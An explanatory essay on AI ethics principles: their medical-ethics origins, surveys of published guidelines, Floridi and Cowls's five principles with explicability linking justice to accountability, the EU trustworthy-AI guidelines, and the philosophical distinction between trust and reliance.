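# Principles for AI ethics, and whether trustworthy AI needs human oversight as well as reliability

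## What are ethical principles for AI, and where did they come from?

Ethical principles for artificial intelligence (AI) are general moral norms, such as "do no harm" or "treat people fairly", that governments, companies and professional bodies have published to guide how people build and use AI systems. Most of these lists of principles appeared after 2016. They tend to cover the same few topics (transparency, fairness, safety, accountability and privacy) and are rarely legally binding. The method of guiding practice with a short list of general principles comes from medical ethics, where the American bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set it out in a 1979 textbook.

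A principle guides judgment without fixing the answer in each case. Suppose a benefits office uses software to score incoming claims for the risk of error or fraud, and staff check the highest-scoring claims most closely. "Treat claimants fairly" is a principle. Everybody in the office can accept it and still disagree about whether the software may use a claimant's postcode. "Do not use postcodes" is a rule that settles the question. A law is a norm that a state enacts and its courts enforce, and it may contain both rules and principles. A technical standard, usually agreed among engineers, specifies how to build or measure something, such as how to calculate the software's error rate for each group of claimants. Engineers who follow it should all get the same figure for the gap between two groups, but whether that gap is unjust is a moral question.

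Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018), in *AI4People*, a framework for European policymakers, treated obeying the law as the least that an organisation owes. They compared it to playing a game by the rules, and ethics to playing the game well. Turning a principle into working software takes several steps, and Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argued that people who agree on a principle may not agree on what follows from it. For example, the benefits office might turn fairness into the norm that wrongly flagged claims should be about as common in every group, and turn that norm into a requirement to withdraw the software if the gap exceeds two percentage points. Someone could accept the principle but reject the norm, or accept both but think two points is far too large a gap, so each step has to be justified separately.

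### The four principles of medical ethics

Mittelstadt recounts that the American Medical Association's first code, of 1847, dealt only with professional conduct and gave doctors a paternalistic duty to do good and limit harm. Respect for what patients wanted came later, and scandals did much to bring it about. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed the Nazi experiments on prisoners. In the United States the best-known case was the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers observed Black men with syphilis for decades and withheld treatment. The outcry led to a national commission, whose Belmont Report of 1979 named three principles for research on human beings: respect for persons, beneficence and justice.

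Beauchamp had worked on that report as the commission's staff philosopher. *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, which he and Childress published in the same year, extended the approach from research to all of medicine, in a field that had no textbook. They arrived at four principles by splitting the Belmont Report's beneficence in two, as the ethical analysis *Gain-of-Function Research* points out. Beneficence is the duty to do good to others, and non-maleficence is the duty not to harm them. Respect for autonomy means letting competent, informed patients decide for themselves, free from other people's control. Justice means sharing benefits and burdens fairly.

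Philosophers call this method principlism. In *Principled effects*, a study of the book's influence, Stephen Smith places its principles at a "mid-level", between complete moral theories and reasoning from one case to the next. Such theories include utilitarianism, which judges acts by the well-being they produce, and deontology, which holds that some duties bind whatever the results. Mid-level principles are useful because people who hold different theories can accept them. A utilitarian and a deontologist on a hospital ethics committee will not agree on *why* a doctor should tell a patient the truth about a diagnosis, but they can agree that the doctor should, so the committee can give the advice it has to give. Beauchamp and Childress later grounded the four principles in what they called the common morality, meaning norms shared by everyone committed to morality, though they did not think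 the four principles covered all of it. Raanan Gillon, who introduced the approach to British doctors, made a more practical case for it. *Medical ethics* (Gillon, 1994) offered the four principles as a common moral language for health workers, but conceded that they do not supply ordered rules.

Beauchamp and Childress had two methods for handling conflicts between principles. Specification makes a general norm precise enough to act on in a kind of case while keeping the moral commitment behind it. Balancing is reasoning about which norm should prevail in a particular case. In their example, which *Compassionate Principlism* reproduces, a physician has promised to take her son to the library but has a patient who needs her. She considers how urgent the library trip is, whether they could go later and whether a colleague could take the patient. She looks for a way to honour both duties before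 deciding which takes priority.

Often no action satisfies every principle. When an adult Jehovah's Witness needs a blood transfusion but refuses it on religious grounds, beneficence favours giving the blood and respect for autonomy favours accepting the refusal. Beauchamp (2003), in *Methods and principles in biomedical ethics*, concluded that a patient who has autonomously chosen the authority of his religious institution has a reasonable basis for refusing. The same principles lead to the opposite answer when parents refuse blood for their small child. Beauchamp concluded that overruling the parents is morally required, not merely permitted. The child has not chosen the faith, so the patient's own autonomy no longer weighs against treatment.

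That is why Beauchamp and Childress refused to rank the four principles in advance. Many readers assume that autonomy comes first anyway, and Gillon later argued that it should be "first among equals". Others have objected that principlism gives no clear answers without a ranking.

Principles of this kind can also enter law, sometimes without anyone citing them. In 1992 the English Court of Appeal considered the case of a woman, T, who had refused a blood transfusion after a car accident. The judges held that an autonomous decision needs three things: mental capacity, sufficient information and freedom from outside control. They concluded that doctors did not have to respect T's refusal, because some of what staff had told her was inaccurate. Smith found no earlier English case that set out the three conditions together, but found them in Beauchamp and Childress's textbook and in a 1988 book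 by the lawyer Ian Kennedy, who knew their work. The court named no source, so the link is only a plausible reconstruction. Even so, the case illustrates specification, since a broad norm about autonomy became a test that judges could apply.

### How guidelines for AI multiplied

A few lists of principles for intelligent machines appeared early, such as the principles of robotics that a British research council published in 2011, but new lists became much more frequent from 2017. In January of that year, participants at a conference in Asilomar, California, drew up a list under the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation. A forum in Montreal led to a declaration later that year, and in December the engineers' association IEEE published the second version of its own principles. By the end of April 2018, a European Commission ethics group and a committee of the British House of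 Lords had added theirs. Google and the software company SAP also published principles in 2018. Jessica Fjeld, who later surveyed the lists at Harvard, told the Berkman Klein Center (2020) that in early 2018 it felt as if "I was hearing about a new set of AI principles every other day".

The dates support her account. *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) collected 200 guidelines and found that 129 of them came from 2017 to 2019, with 61 from 2018 alone. It mentions three public controversies as possible causes. In 2016 journalists reported that COMPAS, software that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white ones. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian, and in the same year it emerged that Cambridge Analytica had used personal data without consent for political advertising. The increase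 in guidelines was already well under way by 2018, so the last two controversies may have contributed to it but could hardly have started it. Money probably mattered too. Investment in AI was rising steeply, and critics suspected some companies of publishing principles to keep regulators away.

Much of this writing follows the medical pattern, some of it closely. The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group settled in 2019 on respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (Floridi and Cowls, 2019) sorts the 47 principles in six prominent documents under the four medical principles plus explicability.

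### What the surveys counted

As lists of principles multiplied, researchers began to ask whether the lists agreed. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) looked for guidelines through four web pages that collected links to them, six Google searches, and the references in the documents they found, adding new documents until 23 April 2019. They could read five European languages. They found 84 documents, 88 per cent of them issued after 2016. Two researchers coded the texts and grouped the principles in them under eleven headings. None of the eleven appeared in all 84 documents, but five appeared in more than half.

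| Principle | Documents (of 84) | Some of the ideas counted under it |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | explainability, disclosure, communication |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | equality, absence of bias, access, redress, the chance to challenge a decision |
| Non-maleficence | 60 | safety, security, precaution |
| Responsibility | 60 | accountability, liability, acting with integrity |
| Privacy | 47 | personal or private information |

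Beneficence came next, appearing in 41 documents, followed by freedom and autonomy in 34 and trust in 28. Far fewer documents mentioned sustainability, dignity or solidarity. The drafters apparently found it easier to name harms to avoid than benefits to pursue.

Fjeld and four colleagues compared 36 prominent documents in *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020) and found eight themes. According to Corrêa and colleagues' summary, fairness appeared in every document, privacy and accountability in 97 per cent, and transparency in 94 per cent. Privacy had appeared in only 56 per cent of the larger sample of 84. A difference that big probably reflects how researchers chose and coded the documents more than any change in drafters' views, which is a reason to treat all such percentages as rough.

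Corrêa and colleagues collected 200 documents from 37 countries by merging two public inventories and searching for more, then sorted the principles they found into 17 groups. The top five again included transparency, justice, privacy and accountability, and this time also a group that combined reliability, safety, security and trustworthiness (78 per cent). Governments most often called for transparency, companies for reliability and civil-society groups for fairness. About 98 per cent of the documents proposed guidelines with no legal force, and only 2 per cent offered practical tools for applying the principles.

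None of these samples is globally representative. Of the 200 documents that Corrêa and colleagues reviewed, 58 came from the United States, 11 from China and one from Africa, although they note that African scholars and governments have written on the subject in forms their search missed. How often a theme appears is also a poor guide to its importance. *Value Pluralism in the AI Ethics Debate* records that people often asked Fjeld's team why the environment was missing from its themes, and that the reason was that too few documents discussed it.

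### One word, several meanings

AI ethics guidelines that named the same principles often differed on what those principles meant. Jobin and colleagues found that drafters who called for transparency wanted developers to disclose different things, such as source code, the use of data, a system's limitations, or investments in AI. Those who called for responsibility seldom defined it. Some placed it on developers, others on institutions or a whole industry, and they disagreed about whether an AI system could be held accountable in the way a person can.

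The meaning of "fairness" varies as much. In Corrêa and colleagues' examples, the Internet Society connected it with economic opportunities for all, while New Zealand's AI Forum meant that systems should not unjustly harm people. A company could satisfy the New Zealand version by doing very little. Views of privacy differ even more. A 2018 Indian government discussion paper called for citizens to know enough to give effective consent to the collection of their data. A Chinese white paper on AI standards from the same year allowed for collecting information beyond what people had consented to.

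Some principles also conflict in practice. For example, developers may need larger and more varied datasets to remove bias, but people who want control over their data may not want to be included. Few of the lists offer a method for resolving such conflicts.

These surveys classify human control differently. Fjeld and colleagues made it a separate theme and found it in 69 per cent of their documents. Jobin and colleagues did not list it separately, and oversight appears in their results mainly as a means to transparency, justice or the prevention of harm. Corrêa and colleagues put the protection of human decision-making under autonomy. So it was unsettled from early on whether oversight is a principle in its own right or a way of serving the others.

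### The lists today

The 200 documents in the survey date from 2014 to 2022, according to Lab Manager's *Researchers Measure Global Consensus over the Ethical Use of AI*, so nearly all were written before chatbots were widely used. Corrêa and colleagues thought the rise of generative AI, which produces text and images, had left many of the guidelines out of date, because few covered truthfulness in much depth.

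The best-known official lists have lasted. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, issued a recommendation with ten principles in 2021. *The generative AI ethics landscape as seen by Chinese middle school students*, published in March 2026, still presents the UNESCO text as a landmark, alongside the European expert group's four principles and the ten that the White House issued in 2020. Australia's federal government and several of its states have adopted a set of eight principles, though *Applying ethics to AI in the workplace* describes such guidelines as mostly optional. Legislators have also begun to act. Corrêa and colleagues cite a count of AI-related bills that rose from one in 2016 to 18 in 2021.

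### Reliability, trust and oversight

Corrêa and colleagues had reason to group reliability with trustworthiness, because many drafters use the words almost interchangeably, but they mean different things. In the benefits office, the scoring software is reliable if it performs as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. For instance, it might have to keep wrong flags below an agreed rate for a year on ordinary claims. Staff rely on the software when they act on the expectation that its scores will be sound, whatever anybody's motives. Trustworthiness means deserving trust, whether or not staff or claimants trust the software, and philosophers dispute what it requires beyond reliability. Accountability is the duty of the office and its officials to explain and justify a wrongly stopped payment, bear the consequences and repair the harm. Human oversight is the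 work of people the office assigns to monitor the software and intervene when its use puts claimants at risk.

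## What do the five principles say, and how do they join justice to accountability?

Floridi and Cowls wanted fewer lists of principles because they thought having so many did harm. The lists would be repetitive if they agreed and confusing if they disagreed, and legislators and standards bodies would lose time sorting through them. They most feared a "market for principles", where organisations choose the list that suits them. For example, a bank that did not want to explain its lending decisions could adopt a list with nothing on transparency and still advertise its commitment to ethics.

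### Forty-seven principles under five headings

Floridi and Cowls compared six documents to find out whether the lists agreed. Each had to be less than three years old and to deal with AI's effects on society as a whole, not on one industry. It also had to come from an authoritative organisation of at least national scope that brought together several kinds of stakeholder, which ruled out codes written by single companies for themselves. The six were the Asilomar principles, the Montreal Declaration, the IEEE's principles, the statements by the European Commission's ethics group and the House of Lords committee, and the tenets of the Partnership on AI, whose members include technology companies, academics and civil-society groups.

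Floridi and Cowls left out five of Asilomar's 23 principles because they were about how to run AI research. They kept only three of the Partnership's eight tenets because the rest concerned the organisation's own objectives. That left 47 principles across these documents, 18 of them from Asilomar. Floridi and Cowls compared the 47 with the four principles of medical ethics and concluded that every one fitted under those four or under a fifth, explicability.

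| Document | Beneficence | Non-maleficence | Autonomy | Justice | Explicability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar (2017) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Montreal (2017) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| IEEE (2017) | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| European ethics group (2018) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| House of Lords committee (2018) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Partnership on AI (2018) | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |

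This is not strong evidence of agreement, because the headings are broad and leave a lot of the sorting to judgment. For example, Floridi and Cowls put privacy under non-maleficence, but the documents connect it with people's control over their own data, so it could just as well go under autonomy. A year before their 2019 article, the AI4People report by Floridi and colleagues sorted the same six documents under the same five principles. The report listed "accountability" as the European ethics group's term for explicability, while the 2019 article listed "transparency". Either term fits, because explicability covers both ideas.

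Another analyst could easily have arrived at a different number of principles. Roger Clarke, an Australian consultant, scored 22 documents, four of them from the same group of six, against a list of 50 principles. A more detailed list is likely to expose more gaps in the documents.

### The four medical principles, applied to AI

Beneficence was the easiest principle to find. The Montreal drafters wanted AI to promote the well-being of all sentient creatures, while the IEEE's drafters wrote only of human well-being. Asilomar and the House of Lords committee preferred "the common good". The European ethics group's version was the widest and included the basic conditions for life on the planet and a good environment for future generations. These differences would matter if, for example, software made chicken cheaper by helping farmers crowd more birds into each shed. That might count as a benefit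 under the IEEE's version, but it would be at least doubtful under Montreal's.

Non-maleficence is separate from beneficence, because an organisation can honour one and breach the other. A lender's software could bring credit to people whom banks had always turned away, and also leak their bank statements. Loss of privacy was the harm that most concerned the drafters, and five of the six documents had a principle about privacy. Asilomar's list also warned about an arms race in AI and about systems that repeatedly improve themselves. Floridi and Cowls noticed that the documents didn't make clear who must do no harm, the developers or the technology, "Frankenstein or his monster". The AI4People report had treated this as unimportant so long as somebody prevents the harm, whether it comes from human intent or from a machine's unpredicted behaviour. But it matters a good deal once the harm has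 happened and somebody has to answer for it.

**Autonomy** changed most in the move from medicine to AI. Patients usually lose autonomy against their will, for instance when illness takes away their mental capacity, whereas people who use AI give up decisions willingly. Floridi and Cowls therefore proposed "meta-autonomy", or a "decide-to-delegate" model, in which people keep the power to decide which decisions to make themselves. They may hand over a decision for an overriding reason, such as the machine doing the job better, but they must be able to take it back. Floridi and Cowls's example is a pilot who can turn off the autopilot and regain full control of the aircraft.

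To take a decision back from AI, people need the skill to make it themselves. A pilot who has hardly flown by hand for years may be able to disengage the autopilot but still be unable to land safely. Floridi and colleagues warned that a loss of skill in aviation or medical diagnosis could leave society vulnerable when AI malfunctions. But they listed this among the risks of AI and did not build it into the principle, which requires only that people can override a delegation "in principle". A hospital could meet that standard even if none of its doctors could still read a scan unaided.

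It also matters who holds this power. When a bank lets software decide on loans, its managers have chosen to delegate and can reverse that choice, but the applicants had no say in it. The *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), by the European Commission's 52-member High-Level Expert Group on AI, gives individuals more power. Under these guidelines, autonomy includes the rights to know that one is dealing with an AI system, to opt out and to withdraw. An applicant with those rights could insist that a person decide, even if the bank's managers would rather not pay for one. Floridi and colleagues also proposed that governments consult the public about which tasks nobody should delegate to AI.

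The principle of **justice** addresses this inequality between people who get to delegate decisions and people who live with the results. In medical ethics, it mostly concerns how to distribute resources, such as places in a trial of a new drug. In the documents on AI, it has at least four senses, and a system can satisfy one and fail another.

- *No discrimination.* The Montreal drafters wanted AI development to help eliminate discrimination of every kind, and the European ethics group warned of bias in the data that developers use to train systems. There are several ways to measure such bias, and they can conflict.
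- *Shared benefit.* Asilomar's list has separate principles for shared benefit and shared prosperity. A lender might treat men and women exactly alike and still offer its cheap automated loans only in rich cities.
- *Solidarity.* Only the European ethics group included this one, which protects systems of mutual help such as social insurance and healthcare. Suppose an insurer's software predicted each customer's medical costs perfectly and without bias. If the insurer then charged everyone their own predicted cost, the healthy would no longer help to pay for the sick.
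- *Redress.* The expert group's draft put this under justice too. People whom a system harms should have an effective remedy, and the draft holds its developers and operators to high standards of accountability.

Redress concerns what somebody owes to a particular person after a wrong, which philosophers since Aristotle have called corrective justice. The other three meanings of justice mostly concern how a system distributes good and bad effects across a population. Floridi and Cowls's argument for a fifth principle depends on redress for harm that an AI system has itself done, but none of the meanings they found in the six documents covers this.

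### How explicability links justice to accountability

Floridi and Cowls arrived at explicability by asking whether people are like patients, who receive AI's treatment, or like doctors, who prescribe it. They answered that it depends on the person, since a small number of people build the technology and almost everyone else lives with its effects, usually without being able to see how it works. All six groups of drafters had responded to this imbalance by calling for ways to understand AI's decisions and to hold someone accountable for them.

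Explicability therefore has two parts. Intelligibility answers the question "how does it work?", both for experts such as engineers and for laypeople such as a bank's customers, who will need different answers. Accountability answers the question "who is responsible for the way it works?" Floridi and Cowls called explicability the missing piece of AI ethics because they thought nobody could apply the other four principles without it. To judge whether a system does good or harm, people have to understand what it is actually doing. To decide sensibly whether to delegate a decision, they need to know how the system would act in their place. The argument about justice has more steps:

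1. An AI system is just only if people know whom to hold accountable when it causes serious harm.
2. To know that, they need an adequate understanding of why the harm arose.
3. To understand why it arose, they need to know how the system reached its result and who was responsible for making it work that way.
4. So a just system must be explicable.

The 2018 AI4People version required that the people and organisations behind a system be held accountable for a bad outcome. In 2019, Floridi and Cowls required only that we know whom to hold accountable. This is much weaker, because we can know who is responsible for a harm without that person or company ever having to answer for it.

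### A loan wrongly refused

Suppose Leila, who has never missed a payment, applies for a £6,000 loan to replace the van she needs for work. The bank's software gives her a score of 540 and automatically refuses her application because the cut-off is 600.

There are several possible reasons. A credit agency may have mixed up her file with that of a woman of the same name who did miss payments. The software company may have built a model that treats frequent moves as a sign of risk, and Leila has moved three times for work. The bank's managers may have raised the cut-off last month because they wanted to lend less. Or nothing may have malfunctioned, and the model may be right about most people with a record like hers but wrong about her.

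Who is responsible depends on the reason. The agency should correct a mixed-up file, the software company and the bank share responsibility for a badly designed model, and the bank alone is responsible for the cut-off. Until someone identifies the reason, Leila does not know where to complain, and she may not even suspect a mistake. The bank's own records will not reveal the mistake either, because someone who is refused a loan has no chance to repay it.

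If the system is explicable, the bank tells Leila that the main reason was two missed payments in March, and she sees that they are not hers. A named official at the bank with the authority to reopen the case gets the agency to separate the two files and runs the application again. Leila gets her loan and perhaps some compensation for the weeks without a van, and the agency checks whether it has confused other customers. The explanation made it possible to identify who was at fault, and the bank's official made sure that it led to a remedy.

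Even a perfect explanation can leave a problem unresolved. The bank may tell Leila about the missed payments and refer her to the credit agency. The agency then refers her to the lender that reported them, and the lender replies that its records are correct. She now understands why she cannot have a loan, but nobody has to do anything about it.

The opposite failure occurs when a bank's complaints manager has full authority to pay compensation but can see only the score of 540. The manager can apologise, and may even approve the loan out of goodwill, but cannot tell Leila whether the refusal was a mistake or stop the same thing from happening to the next applicant.

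Regulators and policy advisers have tried to supply both parts. According to the British data protection regulator's *Summary of the tasks to undertake*, a fully automated system that gives its results directly to the people concerned should also give them explanations they can understand. Floridi and colleagues recommended that people be able to get a "factual, direct, and clear explanation" of a decision, especially after unwanted consequences. They also called for auditing, for court procedures that let judges examine algorithmic decisions, and for an accessible redress process that clearly assigns accountability to people or organisations. For that process, they suggested an AI ombudsperson, a guided way to register complaints and compulsory liability insurance for certain products. They expected redress to rely on the system of explanations, as the linking argument implies.

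The insurance proposal, though, suggests a way to avoid step 2 of the argument. Under strict liability, a manufacturer pays for injuries from a defective product even if nobody can prove it was careless. A law could make the bank answerable in the same way for every wrongful automated refusal, whatever the cause, and leave the bank to recover the money from the agency or the software company. Leila would then know whom to hold accountable before anyone had investigated.

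She would still have to show that the refusal was wrongful. For that she needs the reasons for it or, if she suspects discrimination, figures showing how the software treats people like her. Unless somebody finds the cause, the bank may keep paying compensation for the same mistake. Accountability can therefore exist without much understanding, but it is a limited kind that compensates people and does little to fix the underlying problem.

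### From AI4People to the European guidelines and the OECD

The five principles quickly entered policy. Floridi chaired the AI4People committee of twelve experts, which began work in February 2018 and published its report in November. The expert group's draft, released on 18 December, listed beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy, justice and explicability, and credited AI4People with proposing and justifying them.

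The expert group based its principles on the fundamental rights in the European Union's treaties, whereas Beauchamp and Childress had appealed to a morality that all morally serious people share. The group derived principles from these rights, then derived what it called values from the principles to give more concrete guidance. In its example, the right to human dignity leads to the principle of autonomy, and informed consent puts that principle into practice. The principles therefore had some basis in law, although the guidelines were not binding.

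The draft also widened explicability to cover "business model transparency" as well as intelligible technology, so that people know what a system's developers and operators intend. For instance, a customer might reasonably want to know that a financial advice app earns commission on the loans it recommends. Accountability appeared under autonomy, justice and explicability, and again as a practical requirement, so the group evidently thought it important but had trouble deciding where it belonged.

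More than 500 comments on the draft came in. Some objected to the whole approach, as the title of AlgorithmWatch's *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework* makes plain. The group kept "trustworthy AI" but changed the definition. In the draft, trustworthy AI had an "ethical purpose", which included obeying the law, and was technically robust and reliable. In the final version of 8 April 2019, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), it has three components:

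- it is *lawful*, so it complies with all applicable laws and regulations;
- it is *ethical*, so it respects ethical principles and values;
- it is *robust*, both technically and in its social environment.

Separating law from ethics makes clear that a lawful system may still be unethical. Reliability comes under robustness, so by this definition a system can be entirely reliable without being trustworthy. That follows from how the group chose to define "trustworthy", and someone who thinks reliability is enough would reject the definition.

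The principles also changed. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* lists four in the final text: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. The first three are the draft's autonomy, non-maleficence and justice under plainer or narrower names, and explicability kept its name. The group dropped beneficence, though some of its content survived in the practical requirements, which the group reduced from ten to seven by merging eight of them in pairs and adding a new one.

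| Final requirement (2019) | What it asks for | Matching requirements in the draft (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | people who can make informed decisions; arrangements for humans to oversee the system | respect for human autonomy; governance of AI autonomy (human oversight) |
| Technical robustness and safety | security, accuracy, reliability and a fallback plan | robustness; safety |
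| Privacy and data governance | data protection; good-quality data; legitimate access to it | respect for privacy; data governance |
| Transparency | traceable decisions; explanations suited to the listener; notice that one is dealing with AI | transparency |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | no unfair bias; access for people with disabilities; involvement of those affected | non-discrimination; design for all |
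| Societal and environmental well-being | benefits for everyone, including future generations; care for the environment and other living beings | none |
| Accountability | responsibility for systems and their outcomes; auditing; accessible redress | accountability |

Dropping beneficence as a principle was a substantive change, because a duty to prevent harm is easier to satisfy than a duty to do good. A company that sells a harmless but useless app breaches only the duty to do good. Floridi and Cowls still credited the expert group with all five principles in their 2019 table, which is fair only if a requirement about well-being counts as a principle of beneficence.

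The group's final guidelines kept the link between justice and accountability and stated it more clearly than before. They include a procedural side to fairness, under which people must be able to contest a decision and seek redress. The group explained that, to do this, people need to be able to identify who is accountable for the decision, and the process behind it should be explicable. The principle now includes the sense of justice that needs explanations, which the 2019 article had left out. In July 2020 the group turned the seven requirements into a checklist that organisations can use to assess their own systems.

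The OECD published its principles in May 2019, a month after the European guidelines, and G20 leaders then adopted the OECD's text. Gasparotti (2019) compared the OECD and European texts in *EU and OECD Ethics Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence* and found no major difference, though the European text was clearer and more detailed. Floridi and Cowls found all five of their principles in the OECD text, which 42 countries had adopted, and counted it among the documents their framework had influenced. The OECD splits explicability into two principles, one for transparency and explainability and another for accountability.

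### How much agreement does this show?

The later documents' agreement on the five principles mostly shows that one proposal spread, because the bodies that wrote them were not separate. Floridi chaired AI4People, and Cowls was its rapporteur. Floridi also sat on the European expert group, as did three other AI4People authors, Raja Chatila, Virginia Dignum and Francesca Rossi. The group's draft guidelines openly borrowed AI4People's principles. The OECD's text came next, and Floridi and Cowls say the European guidelines influenced it. They disclosed the overlapping roles, along with funding for Floridi's work from Facebook and Google.

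The spread is still some evidence in the framework's favour. The expert group, which had 52 members and received hundreds of comments, dropped beneficence but kept explicability. People who had to write usable guidance evidently found explicability useful. This is a reason to think the principle is practical, but much weaker evidence that everybody independently believes in it.

The six original documents are better evidence, since most of their drafters had no part in AI4People. But they come from a narrow range of places. Floridi and Cowls conceded that every one came either from an initiative with global scope or from within a Western liberal democracy, and that the framework would benefit from other perspectives. They singled out China, whose government had said it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030 and had shown interest in the ethical questions. They rejected the idea that ethics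 might be a European speciality. Still, consulting other regions from the start might have produced a different framework. Drafters elsewhere might have put solidarity, which only one of the six documents mentions, at the centre, or given less weight to individual choice.

### Does explicability deserve to be a principle?

Some critics agree with Floridi and Cowls about the value of explanations but deny that there is a fifth principle. Frank Ursin and colleagues argued in 2022, drawing on the views of professional bodies in radiology, that the four older principles already require explanations. Doctors who want to help patients and avoid harming them must be able to explain their reasoning, and developers must give them tools that allow it. Respect for autonomy requires that patients understand their situation before they consent, and justice requires that they can appeal. If all the duties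 to explain follow from these four principles, a fifth adds only complexity.

João Cortese and colleagues made a more conceptual objection in the same year. They argued that a moral principle concerns something people seek for its own sake, whereas explicability matters only because it helps people achieve other things. They concluded that explicability is a condition for following the principles and cannot be a principle itself. In 2020, Michele Loi and colleagues had instead proposed replacing explicability with the three principles of control, transparency and accountability.

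The 2023 reply to Ursin and Cortese was that they had misunderstood what principles are for. In the original version of principlism, a mid-level principle was included because people with different moral theories could accept it, and it did not have to state an ultimate moral truth. Explicability meets that test because utilitarians and deontologists both have reason to reject a medical system that its users cannot understand. A utilitarian will want to know whether the system is harming patients, and a deontologist will hold that nobody should use a tool recklessly on a person.

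There was also a precedent for a principle that serves other principles. In 2005 the philosopher Joseph DeMarco proposed adding a "mutuality principle" to the four principles of medical ethics. Under this principle, people should look for ways to make their basic moral values support each other before accepting a conflict. The mutuality principle is about the other four and does not follow from any of them. Explicability could have the same role among the AI principles.

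This is a good answer to the complaint that an enabling principle is a contradiction in terms. It does less to answer Ursin, because the practical question is whether explicability has any weight of its own. An opaque system might demonstrably help patients, leave them free to refuse it, harm nobody and come with full compensation for mistakes. Something is still wrong with that system if explicability has independent weight, but not if it only enables the other principles. The 2023 defence accepts that explicability is subordinate to the other four, so it seems committed to saying that nothing is wrong. The two sides then disagree mostly about whether to use the word "principle". Listing explicability separately may still be useful, since drafters are less likely to forget it than if they had to derive it from the other four each time.

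A further objection is that people are opaque too. Doctors often act on hunches, and psychologists have found that the reasons people give for their decisions often differ from the real causes. A principle against opaque decisions would therefore be breached every day in ordinary medicine, and restricting it to machines looks like a double standard. Defenders answer that an investigator can often explain a human decision even when the person who made it cannot. Doctors absorb norms from their training and colleagues, and anyone can examine those norms. An investigator could also explain why a loan officer distrusts certain applicants without knowing why, if everyone at the branch has learned the same habits. But the difference between people and machines here is one of degree, because investigators can also find out which data a software company used and why a bank chose its cut-off.

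Others doubt that explanations matter as much as results. The philosopher Alex London pointed out in 2019 that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and could do so responsibly because they had evidence that it worked. He argued that patients may be worse off if hospitals prefer an explainable system to a more accurate one. The strength of his case for relying on tested performance depends on how good the tests are.

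One model for predicting deaths from pneumonia learned from hospital records that patients with asthma were *less* likely to die than others. In those records they were, but only because hospitals had sent them to intensive care, where they received especially aggressive treatment. A doctor who used the predictions to decide whom to send home would have denied patients with asthma the care that had kept them alive. Checking the model against more records from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem. A trial might have exposed it, but only after some patients with asthma had gone home. Someone who could see what the model had learned about asthma would have noticed the problem straight away.

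Scott Robbins, another philosopher, argued in 2019 that the need for explanation comes from the decision and the harm it could do, whoever or whatever makes it. He thought Floridi and colleagues had attached the requirement to the wrong thing. A refused loan calls for an explanation whether a person or a program refused it, while software that sorts holiday photographs needs none. The expert group's final guidelines partly accommodate this, since the degree of explicability they require depends on the context and on how serious an error would be. Where nobody can explain an output, the guidelines allow other measures, such as keeping records that make the system traceable and telling people honestly what it can do.

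Robbins also thought that requiring explanations would make modern AI pointless. An explanation helps only if people already know which considerations are acceptable. A bank that knows income and past repayments are good reasons to grant or refuse a loan can write those into an ordinary program, and does not need a system that finds its own patterns. If the bank does not know which reasons are good, learning that the system counted changes of address will not tell it whether the refusal was fair.

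The dilemma is weaker than it seems. A bank may know which considerations are relevant but not how much weight each deserves, and a system that learns from data can estimate the weights. The bank may also know that some considerations, such as race, are unacceptable without having a complete list of acceptable ones, and an explanation can reveal that the system used an unacceptable one. Leila doesn't need a theory of fair lending to see that the missed payments belong to someone else.

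## Can an AI system be trusted, or only relied on?

The European expert group built its guidelines around "trustworthy AI", but one of its members, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, wrote in 2019 that the idea was "conceptual nonsense" because only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023) explains that this objection is different from calling AI systems untrustworthy in the way a swindler is, because Metzinger thought the word didn't apply to software at all.

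His objection draws on an older distinction between trust and reliance. People can rely on a seat belt or the tide as well as on a neighbour. Most philosophers who write about trust think it is reliance plus something else, but they have never agreed on what.

### What trust adds to reliance

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier proposed that trusting people, unlike merely relying on them, means relying on their goodwill. Suppose someone has poisoned food in the local shop. People keep shopping there because they have nowhere else to buy food, and they may rely on fear of the new security guards to deter another poisoner, but they no longer trust their fellow customers.

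Baier distinguished trust from reliance by how people can reasonably react when something goes wrong. Immanuel Kant's habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, let alone betrayed them. A friend who gives away a secret, however, betrays the person who confided it. On this account, trusting someone means accepting that they could harm us out of ill will or indifference, but not expecting them to.

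The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* retells an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter, in which a sexist employer treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. He is reliable, because the women can predict his behaviour and plan around it. But if they know why he behaves well, he can disappoint them but not betray them, and many philosophers would say he is not trustworthy. If the law lapsed or he found a way around it, he would lose his only reason to treat them well.

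Karen Jones added in 1996 that we expect the people we trust to be moved by the thought that we are counting on them. This helps to explain why trust can be unwelcome. Few people mind if a new acquaintance thinks they are kind, but they may well mind if he is counting on them for a loan. Jones later gave up goodwill as the basis of trust, according to the current entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Goodwill in the sense of friendly feeling leaves out the trust we place in strangers, and a definition broad enough to cover every decent motive explains very little. In her later view, trustworthy people treat the fact that someone is counting on them as a compelling reason to act.

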